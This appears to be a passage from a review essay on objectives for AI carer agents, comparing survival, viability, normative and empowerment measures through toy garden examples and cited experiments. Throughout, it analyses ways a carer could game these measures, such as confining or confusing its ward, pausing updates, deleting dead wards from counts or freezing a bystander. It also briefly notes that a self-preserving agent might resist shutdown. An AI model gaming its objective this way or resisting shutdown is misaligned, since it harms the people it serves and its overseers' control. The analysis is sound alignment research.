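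These tests need many runs, because some inconsistency is normal. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons within and across sessions. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same question around 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. Simple models trained on the least stable participants had error rates 5–16% higher than models of stable ones. If a language-model character is similarly inconsistent, a single choice that conflicts with its stated desire means very little, so the designer should first measure how often its choices conflict with one another.

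A persistent difference may mean that the ward has changed its mind. Keswani and colleagues found that some people's decisions came to depend on fewer features of the patients over time, while others' seemed to vary at random. They argue that a system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue, but a list of choices doesn't show what caused a change. A character's memory stream may help, since it can contain the character's reasoning, but only if that reasoning actually influenced the choice.

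An agent can have two conflicting wants that are both real. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to disregard that and order some. A designer could have the carer follow standing requests, which would protect Alice from a weak moment but bind her even if she had changed her mind for good reasons. Following her latest request would let her change her mind but wouldn't protect her from a weak moment. A waiting period, after which a repeated request cancels the standing one, would reduce both errors, but the designer would still have to decide how long the wait should be.

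## Pointing to its survival

A ward's wants may conflict, change or be based on mistakes, but it has to be alive to satisfy almost any of them. Survival therefore looks like the most stable thing a designer could point to. It is easy to observe, since the program has to track whether the ward is alive in order to run it. A count of steps lived also has a natural zero and unit, which the reward register lacks. And because every living thing has to maintain itself, a carer trained to keep one ward alive might look after a very different one without a new list of needs or tastes.

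Before a program can compute survival, though, the designer has to decide what counts as surviving, and the options don't always agree.

### Steps, odds and copies

The simplest definition of the ward's welfare is the number of steps it lives or, where chance plays a part, the average number. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, apply this definition to a simulated forager that crosses a field at constant speed, burns fuel at a fixed rate and dies when the fuel runs out. When its sensor detects food, the forager turns towards it. Its viability is V = E[T], where T is the time of death and E is the average over many runs. To see how much the sensor matters, they added noise to it and ran 10,000 simulated lives at each of 200 noise levels. The noise had almost no effect on how long the foragers lived until it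 passed a threshold, after which lifetimes fell steeply.

A carer scored on expected lifetime would therefore have no reason to repair a ward's sensor as long as the noise stayed below the threshold. The measure also stops working where food is plentiful, because a fast enough forager in this model is effectively immortal and improving its surroundings further cannot raise the score.

A designer could instead use the chance that the ward is still alive at the end of some period, or horizon. The designer could also look at whether a pattern continues, such as the ward's program and memory, or whether a family line does.

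These definitions can rank the same plans differently. Suppose the garden's world runs for 2,000 steps instead of 10, and each step outdoors carries a 0.0005 chance of sudden death. HELP and CONFINE work as before, and the carer has two new plans. Under CUT OFF, the carer keeps the door shut and brings a meal every step through step 1,495, so the ward dies at the end of step 1,500. Under ARCHIVE, before the first step, the carer saves a copy of the ward's program and memory and shuts the ward down. In the last column, a running ward counts as a copy.

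| Plan | Expected steps lived | Chance of being alive after step 100 | Chance of being alive after step 2,000 | Chance that a copy exists after step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELP | 1,264 | 95% | 37% | 37% |
| CONFINE | 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CUT OFF | 1,500 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ARCHIVE | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 37% is 0.9995 to the power of 2,000. CUT OFF scores higher than HELP on expected steps and on the 100-step horizon, but lower on the 2,000-step horizon. ARCHIVE gets a perfect score for continuation even though the ward never runs. CONFINE is first or joint first in every column, so a designer who wants the door open won't get it by switching to another definition of survival.

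An animal's survival may mean the survival of its lineage. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) evolved a population of agents and found that parents came to feed their infants in environments where the young struggle to survive alone. The infant gains only what the parent gives up. They attribute the feeding to kin selection, the process by which evolution favours helping relatives. A carer that counted only the steps a parent itself survived would have a reason to stop it from feeding its young, while a carer that counted the survival of the lineage might let the parent starve.

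### From mortality to care

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues offer a finer vocabulary for agents that can die:

- A terminal state is one from which the agent can reach no other state, whatever it does.
- Integrity is the agent's ability to avoid terminal states, given the present condition of its sensors, its policy and its actuators (the parts that carry out its actions).
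- Health is the likelihood that the agent will keep its integrity over some time horizon.
- Vulnerability is the extent to which changes to the sensors, policy or actuators make a terminal state more likely.

An agent can lose its integrity well before it dies. Over a four-step horizon, LEAVE ALONE has the same 100% survival rate as HELP, because the ward is still alive at the end of step 4. But the ward had no integrity from the start, because nothing it does will bring it food. Two equally healthy wards can also differ in vulnerability, if one would starve after hurting a leg and the other has food within reach. A carer that attended to vulnerability would move the first ward's food closer before any accident.

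The definition of a terminal state also covers some conditions short of death. A ward that the carer has frozen can't reach any other state by its own actions, so it counts as being in a terminal state even if the carer could thaw it later. Taken literally, the definition also covers the locked ward in CONFINE if the program describes the state only by the room, the door and the ward's energy at the end of each step, because that description is always "den, shut, 5", whatever the ward does. If the den had a second corner to walk to, the locked ward would no longer count.

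Christov-Moore and colleagues also argue that shared mortality can lead one agent to care for another. An agent that can die has to keep itself going in a world it can't fully predict, and the best way to do that in the long run is to keep many futures within reach. (They measure this with empowerment, which is itself a candidate for specifying welfare.) Other agents affect which futures it can reach, and cooperating with them usually opens up more than fighting them does. The agent is also part of the world it models and controls even its own body imperfectly, so it has no sharp line between itself and everything else. It may come to treat a partner that reliably coordinates with it as an extension of itself, and so protect the partner as a way of protecting its own future.

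The paper presents a framework and reports no new experiment. Its argument works best when the partner is useful to the carer, but a ward may have nothing to offer. The ward in the garden can't open a door or find food, and the carer would lose nothing if it died. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite a simulation in which an agent, without any explicit goal of helping, gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a pet could move about more. But the designers had included the pet's states in what the agent was built to keep varied, which is much like coupling the two. Christov-Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent with a drive to preserve itself might resist being shut down, and reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous. Neither point settles whether the agent would share the last of its food with the ward.

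### Meaning and norms from staying alive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, go beyond counting the steps a system survives and use survival to define which information is meaningful to it. A system can carry a lot of information about its surroundings that makes no difference to it. They propose that the meaningful information is what the system needs to keep existing.

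To measure this, they choose a viability function, which gives the system's degree of existence at a later time τ. Their main choice is negative entropy:

V = Σ p(x) log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at time τ. V is highest when the system is certain to be in one particular state and lowest when its probability is spread evenly over all of them. The reason for using it is that only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium. If the probability is spread widely, most of it must lie outside that fraction.

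They then compare the system with a version of it whose information has been scrambled:

value of information = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

A bird that remembers where it hid its food will probably die if someone moves it to a random forest, so its information has a high value. Moving a rock to another field makes almost no difference to the rock. Kolchinsky and Wolpert can also work out how much of the information matters by scrambling it a little at a time. In one of their simulations, an agent starts in the middle of five locations and knows which one contains food. That knowledge is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle locations. It doesn't need to tell those apart, so only about 1.37 bits are meaningful.

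This could help a designer find out which of its senses and memories the ward needs to survive. The others may still be useful to it. In the original garden, the carer brings the same meals whether or not the ward knows that the door is open. Scrambling that knowledge wouldn't affect the ward's survival, so the knowledge would count as meaningless, even though the ward uses it to get to the garden.

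Viability isn't a measure of welfare in this theory, which is meant to apply to any physical system. A rock can keep a high viability for a very long time without doing well. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also point out that a system can keep its entropy low without keeping its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. They emphasise that the scientist chooses the viability function, so a designer who adopts one still makes a choice on the ward's behalf.

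Negative entropy would be an especially poor target for a carer. A ward that is equally likely to be in either of two rooms has an entropy of 1 bit, and locking it in one of them reduces this to 0. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's simulation, death is a high-entropy condition, so dying lowers the score. But a simpler program might represent death as a single state, and a ward certain to be dead would then have an entropy of 0, the best possible score. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider using the probability that the system is in a specified set of viable states. This avoids both problems if the designer can list the states, which is easy for the garden and extremely hard for a bacterium.

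Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, look for a norm in survival, meaning a standard by which an organism's behaviour can succeed or fail. They model a very simple cell in which a chemical A makes more of itself out of food F and also decays. Its concentration changes at the rate

d[A]/dt = −k_b[A]³/6 + k_f[F][A]²/2 − k_d[A]

The middle term is growth, and the others are the reverse reaction and decay. The constant k_b is 0.45, and k_f and k_d are both 1. With the food concentration [F] fixed at 1.4, a cell lives if its [A] starts above about 1.76, and [A] then settles at 7.57. If [A] starts lower, it falls to 0 and the cell dies. Every cell dies if [F] is below about 1.1.

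They divide a living cell's possible conditions into three regions. In the viable region, the cell will live if its surroundings stay as they are. In the precarious region, it will die unless they change. In the terminal region, it is still alive, but no change in its surroundings can save it. For each point in the precarious region, they calculate the smallest steady increase in food that would return the cell to the viable region in time. They call the set of these values the normative field. A cell follows the norm when its movements tend to change its food supply in the direction the field specifies.

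The field shows a carer how urgent a ward's need is and how much help would be enough. It also shows why reading the ward's internal state isn't sufficient, since a cell with [A] at 1.5 is dying if [F] is 1.4 and recovering if [F] is 1.6. But the field is null throughout the viable region, where, as Barandiaran and Egbert put it, "there is nothing that the system has to do". HELP and CONFINE both keep the ward supplied with food, so neither leaves a shortfall for the field to measure.

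Researchers disagree about whether the field is a norm at all. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates the view behind it, which is that an organism has to keep maintaining itself, so its dealings with the world can go well or badly for it, and its surroundings matter to it as supports or threats. Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo reply that explaining some living processes by dispositions is more illuminating, and that ascribing norms to agents outside any society is paradoxical. On their account, we can say that a cell moving towards food is disposed to do so without adding that it ought to.

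Even if Barandiaran and Egbert are right about cells, the garden's ward is a weaker case. In their model, the cell's own chemistry sets the boundary between life and death, whereas the ward dies at energy 0 because the designer wrote that rule. Barandiaran and Egbert regard the norms of designed objects as belonging to the designer or user. Moreover, a rule that food prevents the ward's death establishes that the ward needs food to survive, but not that surviving is good for it. Somebody still has to supply that premise.

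### A long life in a locked room

HELP and CONFINE tied on steps lived in the original ten-step garden. But if there is any danger outdoors, even a one-in-a-billion risk, a carer that maximises survival will choose CONFINE. A risk of 0.0005 per step leaves the ward a 99.5% chance of surviving ten steps, and most people would probably accept that risk for the sake of the garden. The carer would still lock the door, because the garden adds nothing to its score.

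Indoors, the carer has no reason to do more than keep the ward alive, however hungry or bored it is. Each step the ward survives adds 1 to the total, even if it is in constant pain, so every life counts as worth continuing. Some patients refuse treatment that would prolong their lives, and a carer trained this way would always override them.

The carer would also prevent the ward from giving up its life for anything else. A ward loses points if it goes hungry for its young or runs into danger to rescue another. The designer could count the offspring's survival too, but then the carer could raise the total by making more wards. Guarding a place or finishing a piece of work may not add to anyone's count of steps survived, even if the ward would risk its life for it.

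None of this requires tampering, but the carer also has many ways to tamper. If a ward loses energy only when the program runs its update, the carer can pause the update while the clock keeps counting steps. The ward then counts as alive forever at energy 5. Counting only the steps in which the ward acts would stop this, although the carer could keep the ward twitching so that the steps still count. The measure can also fail if it is the percentage of wards alive and the program deletes dead wards from its list. If nine out of ten wards die, the survivor is the only ward on the list and the carer scores 100%.

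### What parents do besides

Parents want their children to survive, so they are a natural place to look for a better goal. *Recreating the caring drive*, a proposal posted online, suggests training a "mother" agent in a simulated world. The mother is first rewarded for its own survival. A weaker "baby" agent then appears beside it, and from that point the mother's reward depends entirely on how long the baby lives. The baby may gradually become more capable and eventually have a baby of its own. Researchers would then study whatever mechanism develops in the mother and rebuild it in AI systems that look after people.

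The author treats time alive as a proxy for the real goal and predicts that a clever enough mother would put the baby in something like cryosleep, "farming the points for keeping it alive". The author hopes that training would find a simpler form of care first. This is a guess about the order in which an optimiser discovers strategies, and the proposal includes no experiment to test it.

The proposal describes real parents as doing more than keeping their child alive. They have to recognise their own child, keep track of where it is, protect it from outside dangers and its own mistakes, and work out what it needs without access to its thoughts. They also keep making decisions for it until it is about 25, many of which make it unhappy at the time for the sake of its later success and happiness. A carer scored on how many steps its ward lives has a reason to protect it, but no reason to teach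 a healthy ward anything it doesn't need for survival.

*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) puts this aim at the centre of caregiving, which it describes as developing agents who can themselves care and be "meaningfully engaged in life". It discusses the worry that powerful AI systems could spoil people and make them passive. By this standard, CONFINE fails because the ward, though safe and fed, never gets to do anything.

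Confinement can be part of good care, however. The caring-drive proposal suggests that a good mother agent might leave its baby in an enclosed kindergarten and guard the only entrance. While the baby is inside, this looks just like CONFINE, but a child is supposed to leave the kindergarten. To capture this difference, a designer could remove the carer after a while and measure how long the ward survives alone. In a world where wards can learn to find food, a carer scored this way would have a reason to teach them. The test would be no use for a ward that will always need help, such as the one in the garden, and it wouldn't distinguish a good independent life from bare survival.

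Commenters on the proposal doubt that parents have a single drive that could be copied. One argues that people have fairly simple instincts for infant care, such as disliking a baby's cry and liking its smile, and learn most of the rest from their culture. If so, a simulation that evolves mothers and babies without a culture would miss most of what makes human parents good at caring. The author replies that simple instincts would fail badly in the modern world, but parents mostly cope with it.

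Another commenter points out that people can satisfy the urge to care with a pet, which is cheaper than a child and stays infant-like for longer. People also breed and neuter their pets to suit themselves. A carer with a similar drive might replace its ward with one that is easier to look after, or alter the ward to make it easier. The author answers that parents who already have a child are very hard to persuade to swap it for something cuter. That is reassuring only if training produces an attachment to one particular ward. A reward for "the baby's" time alive doesn't guarantee such an attachment, because what gets rewarded depends on how the program identifies the baby.

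### A floor under other measures

A defender of survival can concede most of these objections and still use survival as a constraint. The carer would have to keep the ward's chance of survival above some floor, and would use another measure to choose among the plans that did so. Kolchinsky and Wolpert provide some support for requiring survival, but little for maximising it. They observe that an agent acting over time almost always has to go on existing to do well by whatever standard applies to it, so a sensible viability function captures a minimal part of nearly every goal.

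In the original garden, requiring the ward to live all ten steps rules out REWRITE and LEAVE ALONE. If the carer then chooses by the ward's time in the garden, it picks HELP. The same structure could govern the carer's own goals. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since August 2025 that AI systems should have "maternal instincts". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) takes this to mean putting care before the machine's own reward. The machine can pursue other goals, but none may ever become valuable enough to make crossing the boundary set by care worthwhile.

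The designer still has to choose the floor, and the number of steps it covers matters as much as the percentage. With a risk of 0.0005 a step, requiring a 95% chance of surviving 2,000 steps limits the ward to 102 steps outdoors in its whole life, and requiring 90% limits it to 210. But if the carer applies the 95% floor to each block of 100 steps separately, the ward can stay outdoors all the time, because its chance of surviving any one block is 95.1%. Its chance of reaching step 2,000 is then 37% again. A designer who sets the floor for short training runs may therefore accept a danger they would reject over the ward's lifetime.

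A floor also doesn't help the carer choose between plans once the ward is in the terminal region, where every plan breaks it. The designer needs another rule for a dying ward, such as having the carer drop the floor and make the ward comfortable. Another exception could cover a ward that knowingly accepts a risk for its young or for a cause. The carer would then have to judge whether the ward understood the risk, and might gain by persuading the ward to accept it, so this exception would need at least as much protection from gaming as the floor.

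## Pointing to the options open to it

Once the ward is safe, the aim of keeping it alive doesn't determine what else the carer should do. If the designer knows the ward's goals, the carer can help with those. If not, the carer can keep many futures within the ward's reach, in the hope that the ward wants one of them. For example, leaving a door open helps a ward that likes the garden without harming one that would rather stay in the den.

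The case for this rests on averages. Suppose each room is worth a random amount to the ward, between 0 and 1. A ward that can pick the better of two rooms gets 2/3 on average, while a ward locked in one of them gets 1/2. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a more general theorem by Turner and others. If one action opens up futures like those of another action, plus others, it is the best action under more of the possible reward functions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this action is better for any particular ward.

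### Counting options in bits

Franzmeyer and colleagues define three measures. Each one assumes that the ward follows its usual policy:

- Discrete choice is the number of states the ward has some chance of being in n steps from now.
- Entropic choice is −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the ward is in state s after n steps. Unlikely states add little to it.
- Immediate choice is −Σ π(a) log₂ π(a), where π(a) is the probability that the ward takes action a now. It equals entropic choice one step ahead if each action leads to a different state.

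Empowerment is an older measure, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use it to train assistants and define it as

E = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S is the state that follows, and H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the ward could choose its actions, whatever it usually does. H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains once we know what the ward did, so subtracting it removes changes the ward didn't cause. If a wind blows the ward into one of two rooms at random, regardless of its actions, its entropic choice is 1 bit and its empowerment is 0.

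In the garden, a ward with an open door can stay where it is or walk through, so it has two possible states and an empowerment of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the door is shut or the ward is dead, there is only one possible state, and empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. When empowerment is measured one step ahead and summed over the run, HELP scores 10 bits, LEAVE ALONE 4, and CONFINE and REWRITE 0. LEAVE ALONE gets nothing for its fifth step because the ward is dead at the end of it whatever it does. No column of the original table put HELP alone in first place. Looking five steps ahead also shows the starvation immediately, since LEAVE ALONE then scores 0 from the start. But FAMINE, which kept the door open and let the ward go hungry between large meals, also scores 10 bits. The ward can't affect its own hunger, so hunger that doesn't kill it doesn't change the score.

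The measures that follow the ward's usual policy behave differently, as the table shows for three wards with an open door.

| Ward | Discrete choice, 1 step ahead | Entropic choice, 1 step ahead | Empowerment, 1 step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the garden | 1 state | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Strays into the den one step in ten | 2 states | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Picks a room at random | 2 states | 1 bit | 1 bit |

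If a ward's choices are completely predictable, its entropic choice is the same whether a door is open or locked. The same is true of a ward that has stopped trying the door after long confinement. A carer that maximised entropic choice would therefore have no reason to unlock the door for either ward. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid the extreme case of complete predictability by assuming that the ward is noisily rational.

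### A door, a dead end and some apples

Franzmeyer and colleagues ran their first experiment on a small grid with the switch-operated door that inspired the one in the garden. They trained the ward to fetch the apple, froze its policy, and then trained the carer to maximise the discounted sum of the ward's choice. The carer recorded which states followed which, and used these records to estimate where the ward could be n steps later if the carer stayed put. Assuming that it stayed put kept the carer from being rewarded for its own movements.

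The experiments used horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps, with discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. In this grid, a horizon of 12 steps is the same as an unlimited one. With longer horizons and the higher discount factor, the carer stood on the switch and the ward got its apple. With short horizons and the lower discount factor, the carer did nothing useful, probably because an open door several steps away adds nothing to the moves the ward can make next.

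In a second world, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a dead-end corridor, so the carer only has to keep out of the way. But a carer with a short horizon and a high discount factor went to the entrance and stayed there, so the ward never reached the apple.

In the open part of the grid, the ward can move in four directions or stay still, and if it moves at random these five actions are worth log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. At the end of the corridor, where its apple is, it can only stay or go back, which is worth 1 bit. A carer that looks one step ahead therefore loses 1.32 bits for every step the ward spends with its apple. Because the discount factor is high, these later losses count heavily in the carer's current choice, so the measure rewards the carer for shutting the ward out of the one place the ward wants to go.

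With a long horizon, the carer moved to a distant cell and left the corridor clear. A ward in the corridor has time to walk out within 12 steps, so being there reduces its options only slightly, while blocking the entrance would take the corridor's cells away. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend long horizons and high discount factors, which worked in both worlds, but they could tell which settings failed because they knew where the apple was. A designer who uses this measure because the ward's goals are unknown can't check the settings that way.

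Franzmeyer and colleagues then moved to two larger worlds and used immediate choice, the measure that takes the least compute. In the foraging world, two agents can take an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. In the tag world, three adversaries chase the ward and three carers try to protect it. Before training any carers, the team compared a ward that had cooperative partners with one whose partners acted at random.

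| World | Partners | Immediate choice, as a share of the maximum | Ward's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Random | 19.1% | 4.0% (normalised) |
| Foraging | Cooperative | 55.3% | 94.3% (normalised) |
| Tag | Random | 26.9% | −7.55 |
| Tag | Cooperative | 56.7% | −2.11 |

Choice and reward rise together in both worlds, though each comparison has only two points. In foraging, a carer trained on the ward's choice did about as well as one that received the ward's reward. In tag, carers trained on choice did better, and the adversaries caught the ward less often. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because choice changes at every step, whereas the ward's reward is informative mostly when an adversary catches the ward. That would make choice easier to learn from, but not necessarily a better description of the ward's welfare.

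Another test used a world without movement, in which a carer hands out three kinds of resource to two consumers with different tastes. The consumers failed to get what they wanted in about 34% of attempts when the carer acted at random, in 7–8% when it maximised their choice, and in 8% when it was trained on their rewards.

The foraging result depends on the arbitrary scale of the ward's rewards. Franzmeyer and colleagues computed immediate choice from the ward's own value estimates, using the noisy-rationality rule. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the ward picks the better one 73% of the time and its immediate choice is 0.84 bits. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, the values become 10 and 0, and immediate choice falls below 0.001 bits although the ward's situation is the same. Measuring choice in bits doesn't remove the dependence on reward scale, because the bits are calculated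 from the ward's policy, which changes with that scale.

### Helping people without guessing their goals

Du and colleagues add the ward's empowerment, weighted by c, to any other reward the carer has. They use the example of a robot that controls four doors to show why this differs from opening every door. One door is too small for the person to use and another leads to a place the person can already reach, so opening the other two is as good as opening all four.

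They compared this carer with carers that infer the ward's goal from its movements. In one test, four blocks surround a simulated person who is too weak to move them, and a robot can shift them one at a time. The table gives the results over 100 trials, with steps averaged over the successful trials.

| Robot | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
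| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither right | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The inferring robots failed when they put a block on top of the goal. In those cases the person waited next to the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, and neither moved again. The empowering robot was slower but didn't get stuck, because it didn't rely on a guess about the goal. Empowerment is therefore most useful here as a safeguard against wrong assumptions about the goal. If the designer has a short and accurate list of what the ward might want, inference is faster and just as reliable.

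Exact empowerment takes a lot of computation, because a ward with five actions has about 244 million possible sequences over 12 steps. Du and colleagues therefore used a rougher measure in a study where 20 participants tried to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a copilot program. At each state, the program simulated ten random sequences of actions and took the variance of the craft's final positions. The copilot wasn't given the location of the landing site. Participants landed successfully 33% of the time when this measure was part of the copilot's reward, compared with 17% when it wasn't.

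The copilot helped mainly by slowing and steadying the craft, and some participants said they had less control over its sideways thrusters. On average, participants rated having enough control higher with the empowering copilot (4.7 out of 7, against 3.6), but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. The result is good evidence that the copilot improved landings, but weaker evidence that people felt more in control.

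Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran this method on their grid, with horizons from 1 to 12. The carer opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 and kept the corridor clear at horizons of 1 and 2, so it did both only at a horizon of 2. They suspect the method failed at other horizons because the rough measure mixes the carer's own options with the ward's.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) use effective empowerment, which leaves out the maximum and measures how much information the ward's actions carry about later states when the ward behaves as it usually does. A neural network can learn to estimate this from recorded behaviour, which makes the method practical in larger worlds. They report that it helped simulated people in the cooking game Overcooked and in harder versions of the world with the blocks. They intend the measure to favour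 the states the person wants to reach over all possible states. However, it depends on the ward's habits, so a ward that always goes to the garden again scores 0 bits.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for language models. Its method, Empower, trains a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To build the training data, the researchers cut a human-written program at a random point and have a language model estimate the probability of each word that follows. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation for which the product of these probabilities stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the running product is 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.22, so the suggestion ends after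 three words.

Participants in an 18-person study preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time, accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. The language model's uncertainty is only a proxy for the programmer's freedom, since unusual code can also raise it. But the assistant trains on existing text, so it can't raise its training score by making the programmer's next move harder to predict.

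### When someone else is in the room

All these experiments measure the options of the agent that the carer serves. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, add a bystander, an agent the carer has no instruction to help. They define bystander disempowerment as

D = J(reference) − J(carer)

where J is the bystander's discounted total of empowerment over an episode, first with a reference carer that acts at random and then with the trained one. The trained carer disempowers the bystander if D is above 0.

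Yang and colleagues generated 100 random layouts of a five-by-five grid for each of four kinds of carer. They trained every carer in two ways, once with a reward for the user's empowerment, measured three steps ahead, and once with a reward for helping the user reach an inferred goal. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the carer can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the inferred goal |
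|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The training objective made a significant difference only for the two more capable carers. Carers trained on the inferred goal froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user, perhaps because its movements interfered with their predictions. Carers trained on empowerment had less reason to freeze it, since the estimate of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random. Some did harm in other ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

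The percentages for disempowerment include cases where the bystander is no worse off than if the carer had done nothing. In one kind of layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner and the carer leaves it there. This counts as disempowerment because a carer moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed it. The estimate of empowerment also assumes that every agent moves at random, including the carer, so it reflects where the carer has left the boxes but doesn't account for how the carer would respond to the bystander's next move.

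To remedy this, Yang and colleagues had the carer maximise the sum of both agents' empowerment. They tested this on another 110 layouts. In 106 of them, a carer that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also lowered the user's reward significantly and raised the bystander's. Both agents' empowerment is measured in bits, but an extra option may matter much more to one agent than to the other, so weighting the two equally is still a judgement about whom to favour.

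### A confused ward scores well

Entropic and immediate choice are high when the ward is undecided, so a carer can raise them by confusing it. Suppose the ward in the garden example strays into the den one step in ten. Over ten steps with the door open, its immediate choice adds up to about 4.7 bits. If the carer swaps the signs on the two rooms at random, so that the ward can't tell which is which, the total rises to 10 bits. The ward still has the same two rooms but is worse at getting to the one it likes. Effective empowerment rises in the same way, because the ward's random steps determine where it ends up.

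Franzmeyer and colleagues' carers could not do this directly, since they had no way to alter the ward's frozen policy, but they could steer the ward into situations where that policy favours no single action. In the foraging world, the ward's immediate choice is high when it could approach any of several apples and low when it is waiting beside one for help, so a carer might keep it hovering between apples. The trained carers helped it eat, but the result could change with a different layout or a cleverer carer.

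This trick doesn't work on the full version of empowerment, because that version depends on what the ward could do and ignores how it decides. A commenter on an essay by the AI writer Jacob Cannell raised another weakness. An AI could sit a person in front of a box that encrypts everything the person does and uses the output to determine the fate of the universe. Every action would lead to a different outcome, so the person's empowerment would be enormous, but the person wouldn't know which action led to which outcome.

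A carer could build a small version in the den by keeping the door shut and wiring ten lamps to the ward's movements. At each step the ward can push at the door or sit still, which gives 1,024 possible sequences over ten steps. The carer scrambles the wiring so that each sequence lights a different pattern. The ward's empowerment over ten steps is then 10 bits. With the door open and no lamps, it would be 1 bit, because the ward could only end up in one of two rooms.

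Cannell recognises a related problem. A person could type some sequence today that would give them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation treats the money as already theirs. By the same reasoning, a door with a twenty-digit combination lock counts as open if the ward has enough time to enter the digits, even though it would never find the code. He suggests counting only the states an agent is likely to reach, given what it can work out. But the measure then depends on the ward's actual policy again, which restores the incentive to confuse the ward.

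### Options that are not worth having

The count also depends on how finely the program divides the world. If the den has seven squares and the garden has one, opening the door raises the count from log₂ 7 to log₂ 8 bits for a ward with enough time to reach any square. Adding an eighth square to the den has the same effect, so a carer that found building easier than opening doors would enlarge the den instead. The designer could merge the den's squares into one state, but would first have to decide that the differences between them don't matter to the ward. Counting options was supposed to avoid that kind of judgement.

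Empowerment counts bad options as well as good ones. If the garden contains a pit and the program treats death as one more state, the ward can end its next step in the den, in the garden or dead, so its empowerment one step ahead rises from 1 bit to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. This gives the carer a reason to leave the pit uncovered, but also to stop the ward from falling in, because a dead ward's empowerment is 0 from then on.

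A ward may also want something that removes its other options. Suppose it starts in the garden and most wants to be in a meadow beyond a one-way gate. While the gate is open, the ward can reach three places and scores 1.58 bits. After it goes through, it can reach only the meadow and scores 0. If the carer lets it through on the first step, the total over ten steps is 1.58 bits. If the carer locks the gate and leaves the den open, the total is 10 bits. This case resembles the dead-end corridor, but a longer horizon doesn't help here because the ward can't come back from the meadow.

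Du and colleagues found this fault in the landing experiment. When they set the weight c too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft has more options in the air than on the ground. Similarly, a sleeping ward can't do anything, so it scores 0 bits one step ahead, and a carer that maximised the sum would keep waking it.

### Is empowerment nearly enough?

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) defends the measure as a goal for very capable AI systems. Cannell argues that people with very different values need much the same things to pursue them over a long period, such as health, wealth, knowledge and influence. So if a person cares enough about the distant future, the plan that gives them the most power to shape it is nearly the same as the plan that best serves their values. An AI that follows this plan doesn't need an accurate model of those values,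 which helps because values change and errors in the model would build up. Cannell also thinks an AI that seeks power for itself needs much the same machinery as one that seeks it for people, so objections to the feasibility of either usually apply to both.

Charlie Steiner and other commenters reply that such an AI would want people to gather resources and never spend them, and might also want to change them into people who enjoy gathering resources. One commenter compares an AI that spends Monday earning money for somebody with one that spends Monday brainwashing that person to be more power-hungry, and can't see how the formula would favour the first. Cannell answers that a highly capable AI could earn the money more effectively itself. If so, the brainwashing would be inefficient, but the objective would still allow it wherever it was more efficient.

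Cannell accepts that empowerment always favours saving over spending. His "almost" allows for this, and he would use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. He thinks the hovering copilot shows only that the game is too short. If the craft had limited fuel and its pilot had years of work to do on the ground, landing would be the empowering choice. A critic replies that the designer then has to say where the long term begins, because a short cutoff produces hovering and a long one produces a carer that never lets its ward spend anything.

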